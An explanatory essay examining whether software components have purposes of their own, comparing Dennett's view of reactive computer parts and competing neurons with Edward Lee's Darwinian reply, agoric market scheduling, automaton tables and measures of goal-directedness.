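# Do software components have purposes? Dennett's reactive parts, Lee's Darwinian reply, and the part played by users

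## The dispute between Dennett and Lee

People say that a spell checker is for catching misspelled words, much as biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood. Nobody designed the heart, so philosophers have had to explain what such a statement means, and many of them appeal to evolution. People did design software, which is a reason to think that a program, or a component inside one, has only the purposes they gave it. Software also has a history of rival designs, most of which disappeared, and that history might give programs purposes in the way that evolution gave hearts theirs.

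The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) and the computer scientist Edward A. Lee disagreed about whether software components have purposes. Dennett gave his view in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), a book about how minds evolved, in which he uses computers mostly as a contrast to brains. Lee, a professor at Berkeley, has spent some forty years building software systems. He accepted much of the book but thought Dennett was wrong about software.

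Lee replied twice. His longer reply is an undated essay on Plato and the Nerd, a blog that shares its name with his 2017 book. He probably wrote it before 3 September 2017, when he posted another piece on the blog that shares whole paragraphs with it and mentions that he had argued the point before. The shorter reply, *Is software the result of top-down intelligent design or evolution?* (2018), is an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The two replies differ in ways that matter to the dispute.

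### Natural selection, replicators and memes

Dennett and Lee both argue as Darwinians. Charles Darwin proposed natural selection to explain how living things come to suit their surroundings. Individuals in a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some individuals leave more offspring than others because of those differences. Suppose a few bacteria in a colony carry a mutation that lets them survive an antibiotic. The drug kills most of the others, the survivors divide, and their daughters inherit the mutation. Before long nearly the whole colony resists the drug, although nobody planned this and no bacterium was trying to bring it about.

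Success in this process means leaving descendants. A mule may live for thirty years, but it almost never has offspring, so its good health makes no difference to later generations. Dennett writes that "fitness means procreative prowess", a phrase Lee quotes with approval. "Propagation" means making further copies or descendants, as distinct from the survival of one copy.

The biologist Richard Dawkins described the process in more general terms in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A replicator is anything whose copies preserve its structure, so that differences between replicators reappear in their copies. Genes are the standard case. Dawkins proposed that human culture contains another kind, the meme, which is a unit of cultural transmission or imitation. Tunes, recipes and ways of tying a knot are all memes. People pick them up from one another, sometimes with changes, and some spread further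 than others. Dennett extends the idea in his book, where he holds that languages, cultures and human consciousness owe their shape to the evolution of memes as well as genes.

Dennett even applies the idea to manufactured objects, quoting a 1908 passage by the French philosopher Alain about the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boatbuilder copies an earlier boat, but nobody copies a badly made one, because it sinks after a voyage or two. Alain concludes that one could say, with complete rigour, that the sea fashions the boats. Lee starts from this passage. If selection can shape boats, which people build with tools and intentions, he sees no reason to exempt software. He counts programs as a new class of replicator, grouped into "technospecies" whose members can exchange code.

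### Dennett's argument

Dennett sorts designs by how they came about. In top-down intelligent design, someone understands the problem and specifies the solution in advance. In bottom-up design, variation and selection produce the solution without anyone needing to understand it. The review *Explaining Top-Down Minds from the Bottom Up* contrasts foresight and reasons with blind trial and error. It also mentions what Dennett calls free-floating rationales, which are reasons for a design that exist even though nobody has ever thought of them. For example, the eyespots on a moth's wings frighten birds away, which is a good reason for the moth to have them, although neither the moth nor anything else worked it out.

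Software is Dennett's model case of top-down design. His example is an elevator controller, whose every response an engineer decided beforehand. He makes the same claim about the internet, which he calls an intelligently designed artifact. He says that in computing research and development generally, engineers analysed the problems at length and weighed costs against benefits.

His book also contrasts the parts of brains with the parts of computers. As Marek Kohn reports it in his review, *Meme Streak*, the elements of a computer have no individual interests, do not compete, and face no risks or opportunities, whereas neurons descend from free-living cells and may still compete for resources. Combined with the claim about design, this contrast gives the following argument.

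1. Living cells descend from organisms that had to obtain energy and materials for themselves or die.
2. Cells inside a body, neurons among them, keep something of this character. They compete for what they need, and they can do well or badly.
3. The parts of a digital system are different. Engineers decided in advance what each part does, and each part runs on power that it never had to win.
4. These parts therefore face no risks and no opportunities, and nothing is at stake for them.
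5. A thing for which nothing is at stake has no purposes of its own.
6. So the parts of a digital system have no purposes of their own.

This reconstruction combines two claims, one about how a thing came to be designed and the other about whether it has anything at stake, and either could be true without the other. An engineer can let a program find the best shape for an antenna by blind trial and error, and the resulting wire still has nothing at stake. Conversely, an engineer could plan every detail of a robot that has to find its own electricity or stop working. A critic who shows that software evolved has therefore answered the claim about design but not the one about stakes.

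The biological half of the argument is also less certain than its numbered form suggests. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books says Dennett acknowledges that much of the book is conjecture. Kohn found the idea of competing neurons thrilling but its value "hard to specify".

### How faithful Lee's paraphrase is

In the essay on Plato and the Nerd, Lee attributes to Dennett the view that the parts of a digital design have "no yearnings for resources" and "no purposes or reasons", and are "just reactive automata". These phrases are Lee's own words, though they have become a handy summary of Dennett's position. Lee does not mark them as quotations, as he does with Dennett's sentences elsewhere in the essay, and he gives no page.

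The closest wording of Dennett's own is about neurons and the molecules inside them rather than software. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes a passage from page 162 of the book in which Dennett revises an older idea of his. He used to explain a mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler sub-agents, until the simplest had jobs so routine that a machine could do them, and he took neurons to be at about that level. In 2017 he still believes that the division ends in machinery, but he places that machinery inside the neuron. He writes that the motor proteins, which haul cargo around a cell, and the microtubules they run along "really are motiveless automata", while neurons themselves play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles".

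So the "automata" of that passage are parts of living cells. If Dennett thinks that living things are also made of automata at the lowest level, then being an automaton cannot distinguish a software component from a living thing, and the difference must lie at a higher level. On his account, a brain has a level between the molecules and the whole person at which something has to work to survive, and a computer has no such level.

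Lee's paraphrase therefore looks fair on the matter of needs. Kohn read the book the same way. So does *Dennett Recants* (2017), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, which finds it striking that Dennett now credits neurons with needs and aims of their own and no longer believes that they work like computers.

The phrase "no purposes or reasons" is more doubtful. Dennett says in the same book that engineers built the internet for "a most practical or vital purpose", which Lee quotes, so he can hardly have meant that digital systems have no purposes in any sense. He also didn't always treat purpose and mechanism as opposites. In an undated reply to the author Robert Wright, published on the website Beliefnet, Dennett described "robotic cells" as "purposeful but clueless" about why they do what they do. He therefore saw nothing unusual in a robot-like thing having a purpose. The sentence that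 Lee attributes to him is defensible if it means that software parts have no purposes *of their own*, but any stronger reading would be misleading.

Lee left the sentence out of the 2018 Viewpoint but kept the disagreement about design. Someone who read only the published column would not learn that Dennett had said anything about what the parts of a computer need.

### Lee's reply

Lee's answer in the essay is brief, and most of it fits into a few sentences. Spelled out, it has these steps.

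1. Complex software took shape as people combined older components and revised them over decades, with many failures along the way.
2. Many rival designs died out, and the survivors are the ones that were able to propagate.
3. Propagation is also the closest that biological evolution comes to having a purpose.
4. Software therefore shares "the same procreative drive" as other evolving species, and Dennett's contrast between living things and digital parts does not hold.
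5. What makes software propagate is the benefit it brings to the people who use it, for example by providing them with an income, which in turn pays for more copies and further development.

Lee supports the first step with the examples of Wikipedia, banking systems and smartphones, saying it is hard to name anyone who designed one of these from the top down. He also disputes Dennett's account of the internet. He says the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for a few of the underlying protocols, which came out of many failed experiments, and had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), a short piece about his second book for general readers, Lee calls the opposing view "digital creationism" and describes humans as the source of mutations in a Darwinian process.

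In the Viewpoint, Lee grants that "Software is written with a purpose" and that safety-critical systems such as elevators and aircraft controls have a top-down character. But he claims that earlier software, the available languages and libraries, and the surrounding culture also shape the programmer's purpose. On this account, a programmer is part designer and part breeder, like the farmers who turned wild grasses into wheat. Few people would deny that wheat evolved just because farmers chose the seed, so the comparison counts against Dennett's claim about design, at least for large systems with many authors.

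The step from survival to purpose is harder to pin down because Lee hedges it. He begins it with "Barring unsound teleology". Teleology explains things by the ends they serve, and it is unsound when it treats a result as if something had been aiming at it, as when someone says that bacteria mutated *in order to* resist a drug. Later in the essay he describes software as evolving through a "goal-less coevolution with humans", and evolution generally as "purposeless". In the Viewpoint he only asks whether our thinking as we write software is a cog in an evolution "whose only 'purpose' is procreation", and he puts "purpose" in quotation marks.

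Lee's reply can be read in two ways. He may mean that organisms have no real purposes either, so Dennett has credited cells with something that nothing has. The words "goal-less" and "purposeless" support this reading. Or he may mean that organisms do have something like a purpose, which comes from propagation, and that software has it too. The phrase "the same procreative drive" supports this second reading. Either reading would remove the contrast between cells and software parts, but they lead to opposite answers about whether software components have purposes.

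Dennett would have accepted part of the third step. He told Wright that the universe as a whole has no purpose at all, and that evolution happens "because it can happen". But he added that processes evolution has produced take on a "quasi-purpose". His example was the growth of an embryo, which selection has optimised over a very long time. Lee's sentence is about the purpose of evolution, whereas Dennett's contrast is about the purposes of evolved things such as hearts, which can have a purpose even if evolution has none.

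Lee's point about benefit also answers another of Dennett's charges. Dennett calls deep learning systems, AI that learns from large amounts of data, "parasitic". He says they depend on human understanding, and that the data they take in has no relevance for them except as more "food" to "digest". Lee replies that this limitation "evaporates" once one sees the relation as symbiosis, in which people and programs depend on each other. He adds that the data passing through a single neuron has no further relevance for the neuron either.

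How much this achieves depends on what symbiosis requires. Biologists can measure a partner's benefit by its number of offspring, and a program that people copy because they like it benefits in that sense. If benefiting means being better off, as a fed animal is better off than a starving one, then calling the program a symbiont assumes that it can be better or worse off, which Dennett denies.

### Four senses of "purpose"

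Much of the difficulty comes from the word "purpose", which has at least four senses that bear on this dispute. The example of an ordinary spell checker is enough to distinguish them.

Purpose can mean an *intention*. The programmer wanted to help people avoid spelling mistakes, and perhaps her employer wanted to sell more word processors. These intentions are in people's minds, and different people can have different intentions for the same program.

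"Purpose" can mean *function*, the effect of a part that explains why the part is there. A spell checker contains a routine that compares each word with a stored list. Developers keep the routine in release after release because it finds misspellings, so finding misspellings is its function. An effect can become a function even if nobody intended it. If a bug made the program catch doubled words, and developers kept the bug because users liked the result, catching doubled words would become its function.

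A system's behaviour is *goal-directed* if it reaches or holds some end state from many starting points and after disturbance, as a thermostat holds a temperature. A spell checker that only underlines words hardly qualifies, but one that automatically corrects each new error the user makes has a modest claim to being goal-directed.

Lastly, a purpose can be an *interest of the thing's own*, which requires that something can be good or bad for the thing itself. If a user deletes the spell checker, the user may be worse off, but it is much odder to ask whether the spell checker is. A commentary on Dennett's book from New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) says that a self-driving car avoids obstacles because people designed it to, whereas even the most primitive organism "really has its own interests", such as light and food.

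Dennett's contrast between cells and computer parts seems to be about interests. Kohn uses that word in reporting it, and the talk of risks and opportunities makes little sense otherwise. Dennett allows that software has purposes in the sense of intention, and his argument doesn't rule out the word-list routine having a function.

Lee shifts between senses of "purpose". When he says that software is written with a purpose, he means an intention. "Procreative drive" sounds like goal-directedness, or even an interest. But his evidence is that some designs spread and others died out, which bears most directly on function because it explains why the surviving parts are there. As a claim about functions, his reply is quite plausible, and Dennett could accept much of it without giving up his contrast. To contradict Dennett, Lee needs the further premise that a component has something to gain or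 lose because it descends from things that propagated.

He does not supply that premise, but Dennett is not in a strong position to dismiss it. Dennett himself suggests that neurons are enterprising because they descend from cells that once lived on their own. If a history of survival can make a neuron enterprising, he needs some other reason why it could not do the same for a program. The obvious candidate is that a neuron still has to be fed, whatever its ancestors did.

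## Whether software parts need anything

Dennett had based his contrast on feeding long before the 2017 book. For its annual question in 2008, the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what they had changed their minds about. Dennett (2008) replied in *Competition in the brain* that he had misjudged neurons, and he developed this answer in a lecture at an Oxford conference in 2013. Lee later summarized the reasoning in these two texts as "no yearnings for resources".

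### The economy inside a computer

Dennett argues that a part's needs in a computer have almost nothing to do with how well it does its job. Power goes evenly to every circuit, whether or not the circuit has done anything useful. Many modern chips switch off idle circuits to save energy, but this does not harm the circuits, which work again as soon as the current returns.

Software has a similar arrangement. Several running programs, called processes, usually have to share a processor, and the operating system's scheduler decides which of them runs next and for how long. Operating systems have traditionally made such decisions centrally, according to *Decentralising Resource Management in Operating Systems* (Neugebauer, 2003). Dennett calls the scheduler "benevolent" and likens the arrangement to Marx's slogan about giving to each according to his needs. In Oxford he said that subroutines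 never have to worry about getting enough processor time or electricity, because "The central committee will take care of everything." He suspects that people dimly grasp this when they feel that a computer could never care about anything. A computer "doesn't have to care", he writes, because its internal economy has no built-in risks or opportunities.

Dennett asks why silicon should be less suitable for caring than organic molecules, though people who share that feeling often blame the material. In the Oxford lecture he gave the stock exchange as an example of fierce competition that is also a computation, since information goes in and trades come out, and he noted that programs were already replacing the human traders. He was defending the view that the brain is an unusual sort of computer, so he could hardly deny that engineers might one day build another of that sort. His claim is about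 how they have built computers so far. Software whose parts could run out of something they needed would be a counterexample to it.

Dennett also moves quickly from the claim that a computer's parts risk nothing to the claim that the whole computer doesn't care. This inference is doubtful, because a robot could be in danger of running out of battery while each of its circuits had steady power until the last minute. The dispute with Lee, though, concerns only the parts.

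### What neurons compete for

Dennett came to believe that neurons have to work to survive. They descend from single-celled organisms that survived on their own for more than a billion years, and he thinks they still compete for energy and raw materials. They also compete for dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals that neuroscientists associate with reward. When he heard colleagues describe dopamine as a currency, he asked what a neuron could buy with it, and his answer was influence. A neuron that receives more of these chemicals grows more receptors for them and can go on making connections, while a neuron without work dies and the brain reuses its parts. He borrows the phrase "selfish neurons" from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. He remarks that if neurons are conscious, so is athlete's foot, but his account doesn't require them to be conscious.

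The best evidence for competition among neurons comes from embryos, which produce many more neurons than survive. The embryologist Viktor Hamburger counted the motor neurons on one side of the lower spinal cord in chicks and found that their number fell from about 20,000 to about 12,000 before hatching. The size of the loss depends on how much muscle is available for the neurons to supply. If an experimenter removes a leg bud early, nearly all the neurons that would have supplied the leg die. If the experimenter grafts on an extra leg, more neurons survive than usual. Biologists explain this by supposing that muscles and other target tissues release limited amounts of substances called trophic factors, and that a neuron dies if it gets too little. Rita Levi-Montalcini, who helped discover the first known trophic factor, nerve growth factor, found that antibodies against it destroy nearly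 all the neurons of the sympathetic nervous system in newborn mice.

Connections between neurons compete, as cells do. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but about two weeks later only one of them still does. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of a kitten shut for the first months of its life, and afterwards almost no cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye. When they closed both eyes, more than half of the cells still responded, so disuse alone can't explain the loss. A closed eye loses most of its connections only if the other eye is open to take them over.

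Dennett relied more on experiments with the cortex. Michael Merzenich mapped the areas of a monkey's brain that respond to touch on each finger, joined two of the fingers together for some weeks, and mapped the areas again. The two fingers now shared a single, smaller area, and the leftover neurons had taken on other tasks. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and his colleagues blindfolded sighted adults for five days, after which the visual cortex responded to touch. Dennett interprets these results as neurons looking for work.

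All these experiments show competition, in that one neuron or connection gains what another loses, but they give less support to a struggle for food. In 1988 David Martin, Eugene Johnson and colleagues deprived rat neurons of nerve growth factor in a dish and kept them alive by stopping them from making new proteins, which would hardly rescue a cell that had run out of fuel. The neurons had been carrying out a built-in programme of self-destruction that the growth factor normally holds in check, so they had lacked something more like a signal to stay alive than food. Neurons get their energy from the bloodstream, which supplies the whole brain, with more going to the busy regions.

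Programmers use similar signals. They can write a process that shuts itself down when it stops receiving a regular "heartbeat" message from another program, and they could make ten such processes compete for five messages. It would be odd to say that the processes then had something at stake. If a neuron does have something at stake, it must be for some reason other than its dependence on a scarce signal.

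The choice between work and death also fits embryos better than adults. In the blindfold experiment, the response to touch was gone a day after the volunteers could see again, too soon for neurons to have died and been replaced. This suggests that existing connections grew stronger and then weaker. Some of Dennett's readers have objected that such changes may be a kind of load balancing, with no agents involved. Programmers often store data in a branching structure that rearranges itself whenever one branch gets much longer than the rest. The branches seem to be trying to stay level, although each step only enforces a local rule. Dennett could reply that we are justified in saying what a neuron "wants" if it helps predict what the neuron does, but the same would then apply to the branching structure.

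### Fitch on cells and transistors

Cells may differ from digital parts in a way that has nothing to do with competition. In *Nano-intentionality*, the biologist Fitch (2008) points to the ability of a cell with a nucleus to rearrange its own material in response to damage, nearby nutrients or other events in its life. He thinks this makes the cell's behaviour goal-directed in its own right, and that no existing computer or computer component has the same ability. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way thoughts are about things, and Fitch regards what cells do as a microscopic ingredient of it.

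Writing for a general audience in *Nano-Intentionality*, Fitch (2015) contrasts living cells with silicon chips. An amoeba engulfs a bacterium, a muscle cell produces more of the protein myosin in response to jogging, and a neuron extends its branches in response to nearby signals, whereas a silicon chip is engraved and rigid. He stresses that there is nothing mystical about this difference, which anyone can observe.

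This is plainly right as a contrast between a neuron and a transistor, but it works less well for software. A program that stores what it has learned changes the electrical state of a memory chip, and so changes its own later computations, which is the effect Fitch cares about. He would have to explain why moving molecules counts and moving charge does not. A better reply would be that the cell repairs and rebuilds itself, whereas people maintain the chip.

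Attempts to measure goal-directedness are unlikely to help him here. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) estimate how efficiently simple organisms search the possibilities open to them, such as an amoeba following a chemical trail or a flatworm regrowing its head. They calculate that the organisms do between two hundred and a sextillion times better than an undirected search would. But a chess program also does vastly better than a player who moves at random, so we can learn little from the efficiency of a search about whether the searcher needs what it finds.

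Dennett accepted much of this. In Oxford he said that Fitch's 2008 paper was on the surface a criticism of his views, but that it was more fruitful to read it as a useful look at the issue. He resisted, however, when Fitch argued in 2014 that the brain's tissue changes too constantly for hardware and software to be distinguished. *Dennet’s WRONG*, a blog post by Benzon (2015), quotes the exchange. Dennett replied that flexible neurons let the brain take on temporary roles, somewhat as a silicon computer does, such as doing long division or speaking French. He said that learning has to deal with the neurons' "semi-autonomous native talents", but that such a skill, once installed, shapes what the whole brain does. Benzon complains that Dennett wants to keep using a distinction he knows doesn't really fit the brain.

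Dennett's answer has a consequence for the comparison with software that neither he nor Lee draws. If long division is a program that a brain can run, then a spell checker corresponds to a skill, and a neuron corresponds to a circuit. A person's skill at long division doesn't need food, so a spell checker may not need any only because it is like a skill. A fair comparison would be between neurons and hardware.

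### The willing slaves

Competition does not clearly separate cells from software parts, because Dennett thinks most cells do little competing either. In the 2008 answer he says that most of our cells "are probably just willing slaves", like the sterile workers in an ant colony. They do stereotyped jobs in a relatively uncompetitive environment, which he calls "Marxist", a description he also applies to computers. Blood supplies a liver cell with oxygen and sugar much as a power source supplies a circuit with current.

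If only things that compete have something at stake, then liver cells have nothing at stake, and the argument separates some neurons from everything else rather than the living from the digital. If needing something is enough, liver cells qualify, but the argument no longer depends on competition. Dennett would then have to explain why a cell needs oxygen in a way that a circuit doesn't need current. The natural explanation is that a cell must constantly rebuild itself and soon falls apart without oxygen, while a circuit without power stays intact and can run again when power returns. That explanation would replace Dennett's theory with one that bases purpose on self-maintenance.

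In Oxford he narrowed the competitive class further, saying that most neurons are probably cooperative too, and that perhaps only some neurons in the human cortex have gone "feral", regaining their distant ancestors' independence as escaped farm pigs do. He thought the spread of human culture might have encouraged this, because memes competing for influence would do better in a brain with more enterprising neurons. He warned his audience that the idea might not amount to anything.

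Dennett's later remarks no longer rely on competition. In the Aeon essay *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) present cells, tissues and organisms in general as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". In a podcast of the same title (2023), Dennett rejects the old idea that bacteria, human blood cells and antibodies are just mechanical things, saying "this won't do". He isn't strictly contradicting himself, since a willing slave can have an agenda. But an agenda that blood cells share with feral neurons cannot come from the marketplace he described in 2008.

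Critics have also questioned how a neuron could have become selfish. Natural selection needs winners that pass on the traits that made them win, and neurons almost never divide. Some die young and others live, which may favour certain kinds of neuron within one brain, but only slightly, since the survivors leave no offspring for further selection. Dennett concedes most of this. He quotes the biologist François Jacob's saying that the dream of every cell is to become two cells, and adds that neurons have given up the dream. He also reports the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's observation that a cell's success in the body depends largely on its location, and much less on its own qualities. Any enterprise neurons have must therefore come from genes, and for hundreds of millions of years those genes have spread by making whole animals successful.

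This matters for Lee's reply, which ties purpose to propagation. If Dennett is right, something can have needs without leaving descendants, as neurons do, or leave many descendants without having needs, as programs do.

### Programs that pay their way

Twenty years before Dennett's Edge answer, Miller and Drexler (1988) had worked out how software could have an economy with risks in it. In *Markets and Computation*, they proposed what they called agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs, or large parts of programs, would own money and trade with one another. The machine's owner would charge them for processor time and storage, they would charge the programs they served, and the human user would ultimately pay. Miller and Drexler thought computers were becoming too complicated for central planning, and they hoped prices would direct resources to where they were most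 useful.

In a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller (1988) suggest auctioning each slice of processor time to the highest bidder. But a process whose bid is too low never runs, so it can't raise its bid. They compare this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". To solve this, they propose "escalators" that raise waiting bids automatically, each at its own fixed rate. The process with the highest bid runs and pays the second-highest bid, which removes the incentive to guess what others will offer.

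Suppose the price of a processor slice is steady at *P* credits. After every run, a process re-enters the auction with a bid of zero, and an escalator raises the bid by *R* credits per slice. The process waits about *P*/*R* slices between runs, so it gets roughly *R*/*P* of the processor. If the price is 20 credits and the bid rises by 2 credits per slice, the process runs in about one slice out of ten.

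*Incentive Engineering* proposes that programs bid for storage space and pay rent on it. A program that others rely on can charge them a retainer, even if they seldom use it. If a program can't pay its rent, the system deletes it or moves it to an archive with a fixed entry price. Ordinary systems already delete data that nothing refers to any longer, which programmers call garbage collection. Under this scheme the same thing would happen through bankruptcy, since a program that nobody wants has no income.

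Suppose three processes share a processor that offers 100 slices in each round. A spell checker has 40 slices of work to do, a program that compresses old records has 20, and a program that indexes files can always use more time than it gets. Under fixed priority, an engineer ranks them in that order, so the spell checker gets 40 slices, the compressor gets 20, and the indexer gets the remaining 40. Every later round goes the same way, whether or not anyone values the results.

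Suppose the processes now bid for time slices. Each starts with 120 credits, and for each slice of work users pay the spell checker 3 credits, the compressor 1 and the indexer 2. The spell checker and the compressor buy the slices they need at any price while their money lasts. The indexer never bids more than the 2 credits it will earn from a slice. Because it can always use more time, no process can get a slice for less than 2 credits, and the price settles there.

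| Process | Slices bought | Credits paid | Credits earned | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | 40 | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Compressor | 20 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Indexer | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

At first each process gets the same time as it had under fixed priority. But the compressor loses 20 credits a round. After five rounds it has 20 left, and its next 20 slices would cost 40, so it stops running and the indexer takes over its slices. Whether the compressor runs now depends on how well it does its job, or at least on how much people will pay for it. Dennett found this connection between needs and performance missing from computers.

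### "An orderly queue"

Dennett had already answered this in 2008, when he wrote that "a bidding mechanism of one sort or another" may settle which process gets priority, but "this is an orderly queue, not a struggle for life". In the Oxford lecture he described "friendly" contests in which a master of ceremonies invites the competitors in, declares a winner and ushers everybody off.

This is a good answer to auctions for processor time. Under the rules in *Incentive Engineering*, a process with enough money is guaranteed to run eventually, and if every process bids zero on the fastest escalator, the auction becomes a queue in which processes simply take turns. In Google's internal market, described in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025), programs take no part in the auction at all. Users bid for the long-term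 quotas that the programs will use, and a simulated auction sets the prices.

Rent is a harder case for him, because a program that fails to pay may disappear. The process would still be orderly. Miller and Drexler (1988) point out in *Comparative Ecology* that the rules of a computational market can work like physical laws, so that a program could no more steal than a person could travel faster than light. But what matters is whether losing is bad for the loser, and orderliness seems irrelevant to that. Firms go bankrupt under orderly laws, and an embryo eliminates its surplus neurons in a very orderly way.

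Ordinary operating systems already kill processes. When a computer running Linux runs out of memory, the system ends a process, usually one that is using a lot of memory. The user may lose an hour's work, but the program's instructions are still intact on the disk, and the user can start a new process that works as well as the old one. A dead neuron cannot be restarted. Going without processor time does not damage the bankrupt compressor either, and if someone gives it another 120 credits next year, it will resume as though nothing had happened.

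Eviction could do permanent damage, as a cell's death does, if the system deleted the only copy of something irreplaceable that the program had built up, such as years of records or the results of its own learning. Experimenters have built worlds in which programs compete for memory and are lost in this way. But a fire that destroys the only copy of a poem also causes a permanent loss, and it harms readers and perhaps the poet, not the poem. A critic of Dennett has to explain why a deleted program would be different.

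Miller and Drexler didn't try to show that programs need anything. They saw "no moral argument for ensuring the freedom, dignity, and autonomy of simple programs" and wanted markets only because they expected the results to serve people better. *Comparative Ecology* treats a program's net worth as its measure of success, comparable to an animal's control of food energy, and notes that the evolutionary analysis doesn't need to assume anything about motives. On their account, programs can make a profit or go broke without wanting anything. Their design does answer Dennett's complaint that computers have no internal economy with risks in it, so anyone who thinks the programs in it still have nothing at stake needs a different reason from his.

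## What "reactive" means and whether organisms escape it

Another possible reason comes from Lee's paraphrase of Dennett, in which the parts of a digital design are "just reactive automata". If they are, adding money and risk to a computer would only give the automata more to react to. But "automaton" has an exact definition in computer science, and it covers much more than elevators and spell checkers.

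### The elevator controller as a table

A reactive automaton has a set of possible states *S*, a set of inputs *I* and a set of outputs *O*. It starts in one of the states, and a function *f* settles everything it does afterwards:

*f*: *S* × *I* → *S* × *O*

For each current state and input, the function gives exactly one next state and one output. Two copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs will therefore always behave identically.

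Dennett's example, the elevator controller, fits this definition. Suppose a building has two floors, with one button for each, and a sensor signals when the cabin arrives at a floor. The doors close automatically before the motor starts. The controller then needs four states and three inputs. Each cell of the table gives the output, then the next state.

| Present state | Button 1 | Button 2 | Arrival signal |
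|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at 1 | Open doors; waiting at 1 | Motor up; rising | Nothing; waiting at 1 |
| Rising | Nothing; rising | Nothing; rising | Stop, open doors; waiting at 2 |
| Waiting at 2 | Motor down; descending | Open doors; waiting at 2 | Nothing; waiting at 2 |
| Descending | Nothing; descending | Nothing; descending | Stop, open doors; waiting at 1 |

Button 1 opens the doors if the cabin is waiting at floor 1, but it starts the motor if the cabin is waiting at floor 2. So even this controller has a memory of sorts, because its state depends on what happened earlier. But the memory is limited. If someone presses button 1 while the cabin is rising, the press has no effect and they have to press again. An engineer could fix this by adding states such as "rising, with a call waiting at floor 1".

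The table has only twelve cells, so an engineer can decide on each one, as Dennett says. This soon becomes impossible as programs grow. Every yes-or-no item that a program stores doubles the number of its possible states, and 300 such items give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers instead write rules that fill in the cells, and nobody looks at most of the cells. A program can therefore be an automaton even though no engineer considered most of its responses. Lee had good reason to complain that an elevator controller is a simple case.

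### A bacterium in the same form

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which turns it in a random new direction. It finds food by checking whether the concentration of a nutrient is higher than it was a moment ago, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. A crude version of this behavior needs only two states and two inputs.

| Concentration a moment ago | Low now | High now |
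|---|---|---|
| Low | Tumble sometimes; remember "low" | Keep running; remember "high" |
| High | Tumble soon; remember "low" | Tumble sometimes; remember "high" |

"Sometimes" implies chance, so the function has to give probabilities instead of a single result. Programmers do the same when they use random numbers. The real mechanism is subtler. *Conscientious Software*, by the software researchers Gabriel and Goldman, describes it as one feedback loop inside another. The outer loop controls when the bacterium changes direction, and the inner loop adjusts the sensors to detect small differences across a wide range of concentrations.

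The table leaves out feeding, growth and division. Adding states for these would make it impossibly large, as it would be for a big program, but wouldn't change its form. Bongard and Levin (2022), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, think the answer to whether this makes a bacterium an automaton depends on the observer. They say anything is a computer to the degree that treating it as one helps someone predict and control it better than rival metaphors do. They list "automaton" and "free agent" among the pairs that people wrongly assume are mutually exclusive. Their counterexample is Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

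The paraphrase faces a difficulty even if we don't go as far as Bongard and Levin. Even a stone fits the definition, as an automaton with only one state. We cannot use a description that fits stones, elevators and bacteria to decide which of them have purposes. In the paraphrase, only the word "just" separates software parts from organisms, by implying that organisms have something else that software parts lack.

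### Correcting a course

A thrown stone and a homing missile can both hit an aircraft, but only the missile changes course when the aircraft turns. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow based their account of purpose on this difference in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

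This account has trouble with goals that don't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have searched for the Holy Grail, although it cannot have sent them any signals. Later writers therefore concentrated on two features of the behaviour itself, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means returning to a course toward the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity means finding such a course from different starting points. The elevator controller has a little of each. It can bring the cabin to floor 2 from floor 1, but nothing happens if somebody presses button 2 while the cabin is descending.

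The biologists Jong Gwan Lee (not the Lee of this dispute) and Daniel McShea found a way to measure both features. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *G* of the *N* observed moves go toward the goal, and *R* is the share that would do so by chance. A randomly moving thing scores about 0 and a perfectly directed one scores 1. For plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and divide 1 by the slope of the line. If starting one metre further away adds two metres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

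They applied these measures to film of *E. coli* swimming along a channel in which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily. Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, which means that about 52 of every 100 moves were toward the chemical, compared with 50 expected by chance. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. They also tested a person who had to find a hidden heat source by touching a metal plate with one finger. The person was more persistent than the bacteria, with values between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances, but scored only 0.18 for plasticity. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two because the tasks were so different.

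The bacteria in the experiment could not digest the chemical they swam toward, so reaching it did not feed them. Persistence and plasticity therefore show where something is heading, but not whether getting there does it any good.

Simple machines can score very well on such measures. Suppose a house's temperature moves toward the thermostat's setting in 90 readings out of 100, when it would do so in 50 by chance. Its persistence is then 0.8, or twenty times the bacterium's. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, rank systems differently, by counting how many guiding structures are nested or work side by side. Only gravity guides a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A dung beetle steers by the Milky Way as it rolls its ball of dung away from rivals, and it has other systems for avoiding obstacles and regulating its own chemistry. A thermostat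 regulates one temperature, so by this count it is only slightly goal-directed.

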